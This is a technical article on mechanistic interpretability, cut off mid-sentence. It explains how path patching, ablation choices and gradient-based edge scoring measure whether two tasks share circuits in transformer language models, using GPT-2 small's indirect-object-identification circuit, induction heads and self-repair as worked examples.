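# Path patching and information-flow routes as measures of how much computation two tasks share in a language model

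## Circuits, patching and what it means for two tasks to share computation

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. Much of this research concerns language models, which predict the next word of a text and can use a single set of weights to add numbers, recall capitals or work out who gave what to whom. Researchers have two ways of measuring how much of the model's computation two such tasks share. Path patching swaps internal values along chosen routes through the network and measures the effect on the output. Information-flow routes trace which parts of the network contributed to a prediction, without swapping any values. Both methods describe the network as a graph.

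### The transformer as a graph

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Text enters a transformer as tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. This vector starts a running sum at each token position, called the residual stream. Two kinds of component read from the stream and add to it. An attention head moves information between positions by computing a weight for each position up to the current one and adding a weighted mix of their contents. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) block works on one position at a time. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into logits, one score for each token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a more probable next token.

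This description comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). The residual stream does no processing. At any depth it is the original token vector plus everything that earlier layers have added, so a component in the last layer can directly read what a component in the first layer wrote. The components therefore form a graph. Each component is a node with an edge to every component in a later layer, and each attention head also has an edge to the MLP block that follows it in the same layer. A path is a chain of edges from input to output.

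GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still use as a test bed, has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP block, for a total of 156 components. At this level of detail it has 32,491 edges, according to *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024). The number is so large because each head takes three separate inputs, the query, key and value, so every earlier node has three edges into it. The head compares the query at one position with the keys at each position it can attend to, and carries over the values from those that match. There are 66 pairs of an earlier and a later layer, each with 144 pairs of heads, and three inputs for each pair of heads, which makes 28,512 edges between heads. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) tested all of these for communication between the two heads, and only 1,051 passed. The other 3,979 edges in the full graph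 involve the MLP blocks, the input or the output.

These counts depend on how one divides the model into parts. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) gives each node a separate copy at every token position, which results in nearly 600,000 edges for GPT-2 small on a short sentence and more than 25 million for Llama-3-8B, a Meta model from 2024. One can also split the MLP blocks into neurons. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) studied models with 234 to 1,188 components, or 229,376 to 350,208 nodes when they counted neurons instead. A claim that two tasks share 60% of their parts therefore means little without a definition of the parts. Here a component is an attention head or a whole MLP block unless otherwise stated.

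### A running example

The most studied task in this field is indirect object identification, or IOI. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-2 small on unfinished sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the natural continuation is "Mary". A simple rule that gives the right answer is to find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other.

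The model's score is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the wrong one. Over 100,000 prompts, this difference averaged 3.56 for GPT-2 small, which preferred the correct name 99.3% of the time. Logits are on a logarithmic scale, so a difference of 3.56 means the correct name is typically about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The correct name's average probability was only 49%, because the model also assigns probability to continuations that are not names. One reason to use the logit difference is that it largely cancels whatever makes the model favour names in general, so it mainly measures the model's preference between these two.

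An experiment on the task needs a clean input that elicits the behaviour and a corrupted input, minimally changed from it, that elicits a different answer. Hanna and colleagues change the second "John" to a third name such as "Sally", so neither "Mary" nor "John" is repeated and the model assigns them about equal probability. Wang and colleagues replace all the names with three unrelated ones and keep the sentence's grammar.

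Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the choice of corruption determines what an experiment can find. Changing the second "John" to "Mary" changes the indirect object, so the experiment finds components that track its identity and position. If the second "John" becomes a third name instead, the experiment finds components that detect whether any name is repeated. Their other example is a pair of prompts about Angela Merkel and Joe Biden, each described as the leader of some country. A component that establishes that the answer will be a country behaves the same way on both prompts, so comparing them will miss it. This is a problem for comparing tasks, because the components two tasks share may be the ones whose behavior a careful corruption leaves unchanged.

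### Patching and ablation

In activation patching, we first run the model on the corrupted input and store its activations, the values its components output. We then run it on the clean input, but replace one component's activation with the stored one and let the rest of the network compute as usual. If the logit difference falls from 3.56 towards zero, the component carried information that distinguishes the two prompts and that the model's output depended on.

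One can also put a clean activation into the corrupted run and see whether the right answer comes back. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that corrupting a clean run tests whether a component is necessary, while repairing a corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient. The two tests give different results when the model has backup components. Wang and colleagues removed all the heads that normally copy the right name to the output, and the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads copied the name instead. A test of necessity alone would therefore greatly understate the role of the most important heads in the task.

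Removing a component's contribution is called ablation, and since a later component always expects some input, the experimenter has to put something in its place:

- Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero. Wang and colleagues got noisy results from it, perhaps because later components rely on the average output as a fixed offset.
- Mean ablation substitutes the average output over some set of prompts. It deletes whatever varies across the set and keeps whatever is constant.
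- Resample ablation substitutes the output on another input, usually the corrupted one. It is the same operation as patching a corrupted activation into a clean run.

In mean ablation, the choice of prompts to average over matters a good deal. Wang and colleagues averaged over their three-name prompts. Every IOI prompt repeats a name, so an average over IOI prompts would still have carried the information that a name was repeated, which is half the solution. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) write in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that both mean and resample ablation have the advantage of removing what is specific to the task while leaving generic processing, such as grammar, in place.

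The type of ablation can therefore change how much two tasks appear to share. For example, a component may only detect that the text is in English. Zero ablation of this component may damage both tasks, in which case it counts as shared. Resample ablation using corrupted prompts that are also in English leaves its output unchanged, so it counts as part of neither task's circuit.

### Circuits

A circuit is a small subgraph of the model that researchers have selected as responsible for its behaviour on a task. They usually check a circuit for faithfulness, which means ablating everything outside it and testing whether it still does the task. The IOI circuit that Wang and colleagues found contains 26 attention heads, and its core follows the simple rule above. Duplicate-token heads at the second "John" attend to the first one and signal a repetition. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) bring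 this signal to the end of the sentence, where they keep the name-mover heads from attending to "John". The name-mover heads attend to the remaining name instead and copy it to the output.

Definitions of a circuit differ on whether it must be minimal. Hanna and colleagues define a circuit as the minimal subgraph that reproduces the behaviour, whereas Heimersheim and Nanda observe that much of the literature does not claim to have found the smallest one. This matters for comparisons because, if several subgraphs reproduce the behaviour, two circuits can differ without any difference in the model's computation.

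### Why patching a whole node is ambiguous

If patching an S-inhibition head lowers the logit difference, we can't tell from the drop alone whether the head acts on the output directly or through the name movers. Patching changes the head's output, and every later component receives that change.

Leave out the rescaling that transformers apply to the stream, and consider one early head and one later component. Let x be the token vector, u the early head's output and f the function that the later component computes. The final stream is x + u + f(x + u). Replace u with u′, and the final stream changes by

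(u′ − u) + [f(x + u′) − f(x + u)].

The term in round brackets is the direct effect of the early head, and the term in square brackets is its indirect effect through the later component. Patching the node measures only their sum. For example, if the direct effect on the logit difference were −2.0 and the indirect effect were +1.5, the sum would be −0.5, and a head with two large effects would appear to have a small one. Wang and colleagues found opposing contributions in GPT-2 small, where two heads lower the logit of the correct name.

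Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, note that whether an effect counts as direct depends on which connections the graph includes. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to separate direct from indirect effects by letting a change reach the output only along chosen paths. This separation is important for comparing tasks. For example, a head could lower the logit difference by 1.0 in each of two tasks, acting only through the direct route in one and only through a later head in the other, and node patching would give the same score for both.

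### Three things that "shared" can mean

Two tasks can share computation in at least three senses. The same components can matter for both tasks, the same connections can matter, or the model can perform the same function in both.

Two tasks can share a component without sharing connections, or share a connection that carries different information in each. In an invented example, head H attends to a name mentioned earlier in one task and copies it to the end of the prompt, where it directly raises that name's logit. In another task, H attends to the earlier occurrence of a repeated word and records its position, which a later head J uses to determine where to attend. H is in both circuits, but the circuits share no connections, because H connects to the output in one and to J in the other. If the copying task also passed the name through J, by the same input, the circuits would share the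 edge from H to J, but that edge would carry a name in one task and a position in the other. Two tasks can also perform the same function with circuits that don't overlap, if the model has two heads that copy names and each task uses a different one.

The IOI circuit includes induction heads, which are known for continuing repeated text. If A was followed by B earlier, they predict B when A appears again. But in IOI their output mainly marks the position of the first "John". Wang and colleagues checked this by patching the induction heads and duplicate-token heads together. Altering the position information reduced the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did, while changing the repeated name but keeping its position reduced it by less than 8% as much.

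Most attention heads seem to have several functions. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) estimated that about 90% of the heads in GPT-2 small do at least two different things. The figure is only suggestive, because it comes from breaking the heads' outputs into simpler features and looking for unrelated ones in the same head. There is a direct test for head 10.2 (layer 10, head 2), which copies digits and also helps to predict the encoded strings at the end of web addresses. Ablating it damaged both tasks more than ablating any other head in its layer, so an ablation study would correctly list it as shared. But as *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) points out, ablation shows that a head is important without showing what function it serves.

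In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) found the same in a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They translated the outputs of individual heads into words. One head in layer 16 gave "cities" when the task was to name a country's capital and "companies" when it was to name a product's maker. Substituting activations from differently worded prompts for the same task improved the model's answers to a similar degree, but substituting activations from a related task did not, even though that task used some of the same heads.

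Circuits that share few components can still be partly interchangeable. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025) studied models that take both images and text, comparing tasks such as counting objects in a picture and counting words in a list. On average, the two versions of a task shared only 18% of their components (heads and single neurons). Yet the part of the circuit that processes the question and the part that produces the answer could each be exchanged between versions with little loss, though the part that processes the picture or list could not. Some mismatch also comes from the extraction procedure. In a control experiment in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), circuits extracted from repeated samples of the same kind of prompt had 79% of their combined elements in common, although each could stand in for another almost perfectly. For such reasons,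 *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) reports two figures for each pair of tasks: the edges they share and how well one task's circuit supports the other task.

### What hangs on the answer

Which of the three claims a researcher needs depends on the goal. For example, someone who wants to reuse an explanation of how a model solves IOI on a second task needs the components to serve the same function in both tasks. A long list of shared components is at best weak evidence that they do.

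Editing a component to change one task can harm another task that uses it. If an engineer removes head 10.2 to stop a model from copying digits, the model also gets worse at predicting web addresses, even though the two functions are unrelated. Li and Subramani raise this worry about methods that rewrite whole weight matrices to change a single fact. They think it applies less directly to interventions that shift activations along a chosen direction and leave the component in place.

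They also criticize several earlier studies for concluding that related tasks share an algorithm because the tasks use some of the same components. Those studies had not first ruled out that the model needs those components for every task it performs.

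## How path patching isolates one route of influence

Path patching changes only what an attention head sends to one chosen receiver. Wang and colleagues used it on single connections to find the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit, and later work extended it to arbitrary sets of paths.

### Four runs of the model

The sender is an attention head. The receiver is the query, key or value input of a later head, or the final residual stream, from which the model computes the logits. Suppose we want to know how much S-inhibition head 7.3 affects the answer through the query of name mover 9.9. This takes four runs of the model:

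1. Run the corrupted prompt and store every activation.
2. Run the clean prompt and store every activation.
3. Run the clean prompt again with 7.3's output replaced by its corrupted value and every other head held at its stored clean output. Record the query that 9.9 would compute from this altered stream.
4. Run the clean prompt once more, changing nothing except 9.9's query, which takes the recorded value. Let everything after it compute as usual, and measure the logit difference.

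Holding the other heads fixed (freezing them) in the third run isolates the route. Otherwise the change in head 7.3 could also reach head 9.9 through the heads in layer 8, two of which are also S-inhibition heads. The fourth run uses 7.3's clean output everywhere, so any drop in the logit difference must come from the change in 9.9's query. When the receiver is the final residual stream, the third run already measures the route's effect. Wang and colleagues often patched a group of receivers at once, such as the queries of all three name movers, and averaged over more than 200 pairs of prompts.

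The third run freezes heads but recomputes the MLP blocks, so a change in head 7.3 can pass through an MLP block on its way to head 9.9 and still count as part of the "direct" connection. These detours may matter, because GPT-2 small still did the task well when Wang and colleagues removed any single MLP block after the first, but failed when they removed all of them. If two tasks both use the connection from 7.3 to 9.9, the MLP blocks in between could do different things in each, and this version of path patching would not detect the difference.

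More recent work often defines the method differently. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, describes path patching as replacing the activation on a single edge. If the MLP blocks are nodes of the graph, the edge from head 7.3 to head 9.9 no longer includes the paths that pass through them. Two studies that report a connection between the same two heads can therefore be measuring different sets of paths.

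### Working backwards from the logits

Wang and colleagues started at the output and asked which heads affect it directly. They then made those heads the receivers, asked which earlier heads affect them, and repeated this step back towards the input.

| Receiver | Heads with large effects | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Logits | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Name movers (patching them lowers the logit difference) |
| Logits | 10.7, 11.10 | Negative name movers (patching them raises it) |
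| Name movers' queries | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | S-inhibition heads |
| S-inhibition heads' values | 0.1, 3.0 and two others | Duplicate-token heads and induction heads |
| Induction heads' keys | 2.2, 4.11 | Previous-token heads |

At each step the researcher has to decide which of a head's three inputs to examine. For the name movers, Wang and colleagues chose the queries, because the values seemed only to copy the attended token and the keys at "Mary" come too early in the sentence to hold much information about the task. They checked the result by patching the paths from all four S-inhibition heads to these queries at once, which shifted the name movers' attention from "Mary" towards the first "John".

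Treating a head's inputs separately can reveal effects that would partly cancel in a single score for the whole connection. For example, the duplicate-token heads 0.1 and 3.0 affect the S-inhibition heads through both their value and key inputs, but in opposite directions.

In this search, the researcher has to choose the receivers, the inputs and the size of effect that counts as large. ACDC, the automatic procedure of Conmy and colleagues, instead works backwards from the output, testing every edge and removing those whose effect falls below a threshold. *APP* (2025) uses another automatic version, restricted to attention heads. Its threshold depends on how much the effects vary and is stricter for heads further from the receiver. Other methods use gradients to estimate the effects without a separate run for each edge.

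### Testing a set of paths

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, turned the method into a test of any claim that a given set of paths is responsible for a behaviour. Their running example is a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its output to its input:

G(x) = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

The input x appears four times, once for each path to the output. They copy the graph until each path has its own input, which amounts to giving each x its own label:

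G(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄) = f₁(f₀(x₁) + x₂) + f₀(x₃) + x₄

When all four places hold the same value, this is the original network. Changing only x₁ affects only the path that runs through f₀ and then f₁.

A hypothesis specifies the important paths, a set of clean and corrupted inputs, and a measure of how much two outputs differ. To test it, we give the clean input to the important paths and the corrupted input to all the others. If the hypothesis is right, the output should barely change. The backward search instead patches a path and looks for a large change.

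The average unexplained effect is the average difference between the patched output and the original. The average total effect is the same quantity when every path receives the corrupted input. Then

proportion explained = 1 − (average unexplained effect ÷ average total effect).

It is 100% if all paths count as important and 0% if none do. It can also be negative, because corrupting some of the paths can move the output further than corrupting all of them.

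For example, let f₀(x) = 2x and f₁(a) = a², with a clean input of 1 and a corrupted input of 0. The clean output is 3² + 2 + 1 = 12.

| Paths given the corrupted input | Output | Drop | Proportion explained by the other paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 0 | 100% |
| Through f₀, then f₁ | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| Straight into f₁ | 7 | 5 | 58% |
| Both of the paths into f₁ | 3 | 9 | 25% |
| Through f₀ only | 10 | 2 | 83% |
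| All four | 0 | 12 | 0% |

Patching the whole node f₀ would lower the output by 10, of which 8 comes through f₁ and 2 through the direct route.

Path patching gives all the unimportant paths the same corrupted input because some paths cancel each other. If f₀(x) were −x, the path through f₀ alone and the direct path to the output would each have a large effect, but together they would contribute nothing. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues want such a pair to count as unimportant, which requires giving both paths the same input. They note that the cancellation may hold only on the prompts tested. A pair of paths could therefore drop out of one task's circuit and remain in another's, even though the weights are the same.

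Testing paths one at a time is rarely practical because each attention layer or MLP block doubles their number. GPT-2 small has 12 of each, which gives 2²⁴ (about 17 million) paths even without splitting the attention layers into heads. Researchers instead test families of paths together.

A high score shows that the chosen paths are sufficient, but not that they are all the paths the model uses. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of identical components that decide an answer by majority vote, where any majority explains the behaviour perfectly. If a model uses five such heads for both tasks, one researcher might describe task A with heads 1, 2 and 3, and another might describe task B with heads 3, 4 and 5. Both circuits would score 100%, but they would share only one of the five heads.

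### The induction-head test

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues applied their test to the standard explanation of induction. In that explanation, a previous-token head marks each position with the token before it. When a token A reappears, an induction head in a later layer attends to the position marked with A and copies the token there.

They used a small transformer with two layers of eight heads and no MLP blocks. From the attention patterns, they identified one previous-token head (0.0) and two induction heads (1.5 and 1.6). They measured the change in the model's loss on each token, which depends on the probability the model gave the actual next token. On their scale, 0% means a hypothesis does no better than assuming the induction heads don't matter.

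The first hypothesis, All-Initial, allowed only the paths in the standard explanation. The queries and values of the induction heads could depend only on the token at their own position, and the keys only on the previous-token head. The hypothesis explained 48.7% when only the queries were restricted, 64.1% when only the values were, and 53.3% when only the keys were. With all three restricted, it explained 28.2%. Later hypotheses added paths in three steps.

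| Hypothesis | What it adds | Proportion explained |
|---|---|---|
| All-Initial | (standard explanation) | 28.2% |
| All-Positional | The same tokens, read through any first-layer head | 48.6% |
| All-Long | A window of three tokens, so that longer phrases can match | 55.2% |
| All-Final | Paths that let head 1.5 copy repeated tokens without a match | 73.5% |

The first addition was needed because several first-layer heads attend from a token to itself, so the induction heads can read that token from those first-layer heads' outputs as well as directly from the residual stream. The second accounts for other first-layer heads, particularly head 0.6, that attend to several recent tokens.

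The third came from looking at individual predictions. The patched model did worse on names such as "Newport" when they reappeared in an article, even where no earlier phrase matched. Head 1.5 also seems to raise the probability of any earlier token of a kind that tends to recur. All-Long left 24% of the total effect unexplained on tokens where induction helps, and 54% on tokens where copying any uncommon earlier word helps.

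The standard explanation was correct but covered less than a third of these heads' effect. If a researcher found the same minimal induction circuit in two tasks, most of the heads' effect could still come from paths outside it, and those paths might differ between the tasks. Head 1.5 could also appear in both circuits while matching phrases in one task and repeating names in the other.

### Path effects do not add up

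In the toy network, patching the path through f₀ and f₁ lowers the output by 8, and patching the path straight into f₁ lowers it by 5. Patching both lowers it by 9 rather than 13 because f₁ squares the sum of its inputs: (2 + 1)² = 2² + 1² + 4. Patching either path removes the last term, so adding the two separate effects counts it twice.

The effects also depend on which run we start from. If we start from the corrupted run, whose output is 0, restoring only the path through f₀ and f₁ raises the output by 4, and restoring only the path straight into f₁ raises it by 1. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that in general the effect of corrupting a component in a clean run equals the effect of restoring it in a corrupted run plus an interaction term, which measures how far the component's effect depends on the rest of the model. In the toy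 network the interaction is 4 for both paths, since 8 = 4 + 4 and 5 = 1 + 4.

The interaction grows with the difference between the two inputs. If the corrupted input is 0.5 instead of 0, the two separate drops are 5 and 2.75 and the joint drop is 6.75, so the interaction shrinks from 4 to 1. The same happens in language models. For IOI in GPT-2 small, Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all the heads by both kinds of effect. The correlation between the rankings was 0.92 when the corrupted prompt only swapped the two names, and 0.51 when it used three unrelated names. In GPT-2 Medium, it was as low as 0.15.

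Some of the most important heads rank very differently when restored than when corrupted. With the three-name corruption, restoring name mover 9.9 raises the logit difference by 2.58, more than any other head does. Corrupting it in a clean run lowers the difference by only 0.29, which ranks it twelfth. The duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads have clear effects when corrupted but almost none when restored, because their signal helps only if the heads that depend on it are working too.

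Groups of heads also interact. Ablating the 26 heads of the IOI circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Ablating only the heads outside the circuit lowered it by 1.44, so those heads help while the circuit is intact. Once the circuit is ablated, they push the model towards the wrong name, so ablating them as well raises the logit difference by 1.08.

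These experiments patched whole heads, but the same arithmetic applies to any two paths that meet in a nonlinear component. The result of an automatic search can therefore depend on the order in which it tests edges. Suppose a search removes any path into f₁ whose effect is below 6. If it tests the straight path first, it finds an effect of 5 and removes that path. The path through f₀ then has an effect of only 4, so the search removes it too. If the search tests the path through f₀ first, it finds an effect of 8 and keeps that path.

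A comparison of two tasks can mislead if their corruptions differ in strength. If one corruption changes a single word and the other replaces every name, interactions will distort the second task's scores far more than the first's. A head that does the same work in both tasks could then rank near the top in one and much lower in the other.

### What the corrupted input hides

Patching misses whatever both prompts have in common, as with the Merkel and Biden prompts. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues show this with GPT-2 small and the unfinished sentence "The organization estimates that [N]-", where N is a number. The model usually continues with another number. The researchers suspected that heads 5.6 and 6.1 help to recognise that the text before the hyphen is a number.

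When Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues corrupted the input to head 5.6 with random noise, the probability of a numerical continuation fell from 88.1% to 82.5%. For head 6.1, it fell to 83.9%. When they instead patched in the heads' activations from a prompt with a different number, the probability stayed at about 88%, even when they patched all the heads. Both prompts contain a number, so patching between them does not reveal number recognition. The researchers regard this as an advantage because they wanted to find the heads that use the value of N. But if two tasks both need number recognition, and both corruptions replace one number with another, a comparison will miss this shared computation.

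The same happens with the induction heads in the IOI circuit. With the three-name corruption, induction head 5.5 ranks second among all heads. Vaidyanathan and colleagues report that, for the same model and task, all four induction heads fall outside the top 26 if the corrupted prompt only swaps the names, which leaves one of them repeated. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, concludes that the corrupted input largely defines the task and therefore pairs each prompt with a fixed type of corruption.

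The choice of corrupted prompts matters particularly when each task has its own. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) used path patching to compare IOI with a task where the model names the colour of one object from a list of coloured objects. The corrupted prompts for the colour task change only which object the question is about, so the new object also appears twice, once in the list and once in the question. A head that only detects repetition will therefore behave the same way on the original and corrupted prompts and look irrelevant. The three-name corruption for IOI removes the repetition, so the same head would look important in that task. A comparison that paired these two corruptions could list the head as specific to IOI even if both tasks use it.

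Dunefsky and Cohan (2024) studied how GPT-Neo-1.3B, an open model with 24 layers, chooses between "she" and "he" and between "her" and "him". They used the same corruption for both tasks, swapping a typically male name with a typically female one, so different corruptions cannot explain any mismatch between the results. The same three heads (17.14, 13.11 and 15.13) had the largest effects in both tasks, in the same order, though the fourth head differed. The comparison only covers components that respond to the gender of the name. It leaves out components that determine whether the sentence needs "she" or "her", where the two tasks would be expected to differ.

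The choice of corruption also affects the size of the scores. For example, a head might add 1.0 to the logit difference by copying the right name. If its activation is replaced with one from a prompt with three unrelated names, it copies an irrelevant name and adds about 0, a drop of 1.0. If the replacement comes from a prompt with the names swapped, it copies the wrong name and adds about −1.0, a drop of 2.0. A fixed threshold of 1.5 would include the head only in the second case, so scores from different corruptions need to be rescaled before they are compared.

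A broader corruption, such as random noise, reveals more components, but it can disrupt processing that has little to do with the task. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), adding noise to the second "John" in IOI prompts reduced the probability of the correct name from 48.1% to 12.9%. If the model had only become undecided between the two names, each would have kept about 24%, so the noise probably disrupted more than the detection of the repeated name. A broad corruption could make two tasks look more alike, because general-purpose components would appear in both circuits. A narrow corruption tends to make them look less alike. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow corruptions for finding out what a component tracks, and varied prompts for confirming that a circuit is complete.

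### Backup heads and self-repair

In self-repair, other components take over from ablated ones, as the backup heads do for the name mover heads in the indirect object identification (IOI) task. Self-repair affects path patching in some places but not in others.

When patching the path from a name mover to the logits, the procedure holds every other head at its clean output, so the backup heads cannot respond and the name mover's direct effect is visible. This let Wang and colleagues find the name movers even though the model performs almost as well without them. When the receiver is earlier in the model, such as a name mover's query, every later head recomputes in the fourth run, and the backup heads can compensate for the change.

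The backups are harder to find, because most of them contribute little while the name movers are working. Wang and colleagues found them only by removing the name movers and repeating the path patching. They labelled eight heads as backups. Four behave much like name movers, and the other four attend to the names in different ways.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) later measured the handover in more detail in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. When they removed the three name movers on their own set of IOI prompts, the logit difference fell from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' combined direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Holding the backups at their original outputs as well lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57, so the backups' response causes part of the repair. They also prove that no score measured on single components in the intact model can always distinguish a fully dormant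 backup from an irrelevant head. Their method compares each head's effect before and after removing the name movers. It ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, against 67% for the best method that used only the intact model.

Self-repair can reverse the ranking of components by measured effect. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, found that ordinary patching gave the backups as a group a larger effect (0.74) than the name movers (0.14). When they held varying sets of later heads at their clean values, as path patching does, the name movers had an effect of 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

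Some self-repair comes from sources other than backup heads. According to *Copy Suppression* (2023), the two negative name movers account for 39% of self-repair in IOI. They normally suppress the names that the name movers promote, and they do this less when the name movers are removed. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) traced another part to layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream before the model uses it. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the rescaling amplifies everything that remains. They estimate that this offsets roughly 30% of a head's direct effect on average. Some neurons in the MLP blocks also cancel part of a head's output and stop doing so when the head is removed. Wang and colleagues' procedure recomputes both the normalisation and the MLP blocks, so freezing the other heads does not prevent either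 of them from causing self-repair.

It is less clear how common self-repair is. Rushing and Nanda found it in several families of models on ordinary text, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from one token to the next. They had the impression that induction and previous-token heads are not repaired. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, in four models, removing a circuit that distinguishes living from non-living things and searching again with the same method turned up no compact circuit that could replace it. This suggests that the IOI circuit may be unusually redundant, although a backup could still be spread over many components.

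Rushing and Nanda think circuit discovery can often work despite self-repair, because a few components matter far more than the rest and still stand out after losing part of their measured effect. The errors mostly concern borderline components. These errors matter more when comparing tasks, because an overlap figure usually counts a borderline head as much as a central one.

Suppose two tasks both use head H, but only the first has a backup for it. Patching a path into H then has a small effect in the first task and a large one in the second, so H looks specific to the second. Using different corruptions for the two tasks makes this worse, because the amount of repair depends on what replaces the head's output. For one head in Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda found that normalisation amplified the rest of the residual stream on 91% of tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output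 on another text, on 99% when they replaced it with its average, and on every token when they replaced it with zero.

A researcher can check for self-repair by removing the main heads of the first task's circuit and patching H again. If H now has a large effect, it was missing from the first circuit because of self-repair, and its absence is only weak evidence about whether the two tasks share it.

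## How edges are scored and selected, and how much the choice matters

Patching is slow because every edge needs its own run of the model. Testing all 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of prompts takes more than 32 million runs. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) points out that a larger model has more edges and that each run takes more compute. Most comparisons of tasks since 2024 therefore use gradients to estimate the effect of patching each edge, then apply a rule to pick the circuit's edges. The choice of estimate matters a good deal, because two methods applied to the same task can produce circuits that have less in common than one method's circuits for two different tasks.

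### Estimating a patch from gradients

A gradient measures how fast one quantity changes when another changes slightly. After an ordinary run of the model, a single backward pass gives the gradient of the logit difference with respect to every activation in the network. Edge attribution patching (EAP), which Hanna and colleagues credit to Neel Nanda, multiplies this gradient by the size of the change that patching would make. For an edge from sender u to receiver v,

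EAP score = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∇ᵥM(x)

Here zᵤ is the sender's output on the clean input x, z′ᵤ is its output on the corrupted input x′, and ∇ᵥM is the gradient of the metric M with respect to the receiver's input. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to score every edge.

The estimate is exact only if the metric changes in a straight line between the two inputs. In the toy network, f₀(x) = 2x and f₁(a) = a², with a clean input of 1 and a corrupted input of 0. Patching the edge from f₀ to f₁ replaces f₀'s output of 2 with 0, which changes the network's output by −8. EAP multiplies that change of −2 by the slope of a² at the clean value a = 3, which is 6, so the score is −12. This overestimates the size of the effect because the slope shrinks as a falls.

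Hanna and colleagues reduce this error by averaging gradients at several points between the two inputs. They call the method EAP-IG, for integrated gradients:

EAP-IG score = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · (1/m) Σ ∇ᵥM(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)), summed over k = 1, …, m

In a language model, x and x′ are the token vectors of the two prompts, because words themselves can't be blended. With m = 5, the toy network runs on the inputs 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. The slopes at f₁ are 1.2, 2.4, 3.6, 4.8 and 6, which average 3.6, so the score is −7.2.

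With more steps, the score would approach −6 and get no closer to −8. This is because EAP-IG varies the whole input, which also shrinks the other signal into f₁, whereas patching holds that signal at its clean value. The limit's size, 6, is halfway between the 8 that the output loses when we corrupt this edge in a clean run and the 4 that it gains when we restore the edge in a corrupted run. A variant called EAP-IG-activations varies only the sender's output, so its score would approach −8 in this network, but it needs separate runs for each layer.

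EAP can also miss an important edge completely. Suppose f₁ passes its input on unchanged up to a maximum of 2. The clean input to f₁ is 3, so its output is 2. Patching the edge from f₀ reduces both the input and the output to 1, so the output changes by −1. But the slope at 3 is zero, so EAP scores the edge 0. Three of the five EAP-IG steps fall where the slope is 1, so EAP-IG scores the edge −1.2.

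The same problem prevents EAP from using KL divergence, which measures how far patching shifts the model's whole output distribution. KL divergence is at its minimum of zero in the unpatched run, so its gradient there is zero for every edge. EAP-IG can use KL divergence because the gradients at the blended inputs are nonzero. *EAP-GP* (2025) replaces the straight line between the inputs with a path that adapts to the model, to avoid stretches where the gradient is close to zero.

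### Relevance patching

Relevance patching, or RelP (Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025), keeps the activation difference but replaces the gradient. It takes the replacement from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique that divides a model's output among the inputs of each layer in turn. The backward pass treats some quantities as constants, including attention weights and the scale factor in layer normalisation. Where the model multiplies two signals, the backward pass halves the gradient to avoid counting their product twice. In the toy network, a² is a multiplied by itself, so the slope of 6 becomes 3.

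| Method | Edge from f₀ to f₁ | Edge from the input to f₁ |
|---|---|---|
| Patching | −8 | −5 |
| EAP | −12 | −6 |
| EAP-IG, five steps | −7.2 | −3.6 |
| RelP | −6 | −3 |

All four methods rank the two edges in the same order, but a threshold of 4 would keep both edges under patching or EAP and only the first under EAP-IG or RelP.

Jafari and colleagues compared RelP with plain attribution patching, which applies the EAP idea to whole components, on 100 pairs of IOI prompts. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with real patching effects was 0.956 for RelP and 0.006 for attribution patching. They compared RelP with integrated gradients only on circuits of sparse features in Pythia-70M, where the two did about equally well, so their results don't show that RelP is better than EAP-IG.

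RelP may also miss some connections. If attention weights are treated as constants, no credit can pass through a head's queries or keys. The S-inhibition heads in IOI work by changing the name movers' queries, so a strict version of the rule would score those edges zero.

### How faithful the estimated circuits are

Hanna and colleagues tested the estimates on six tasks in GPT-2 small. They measured

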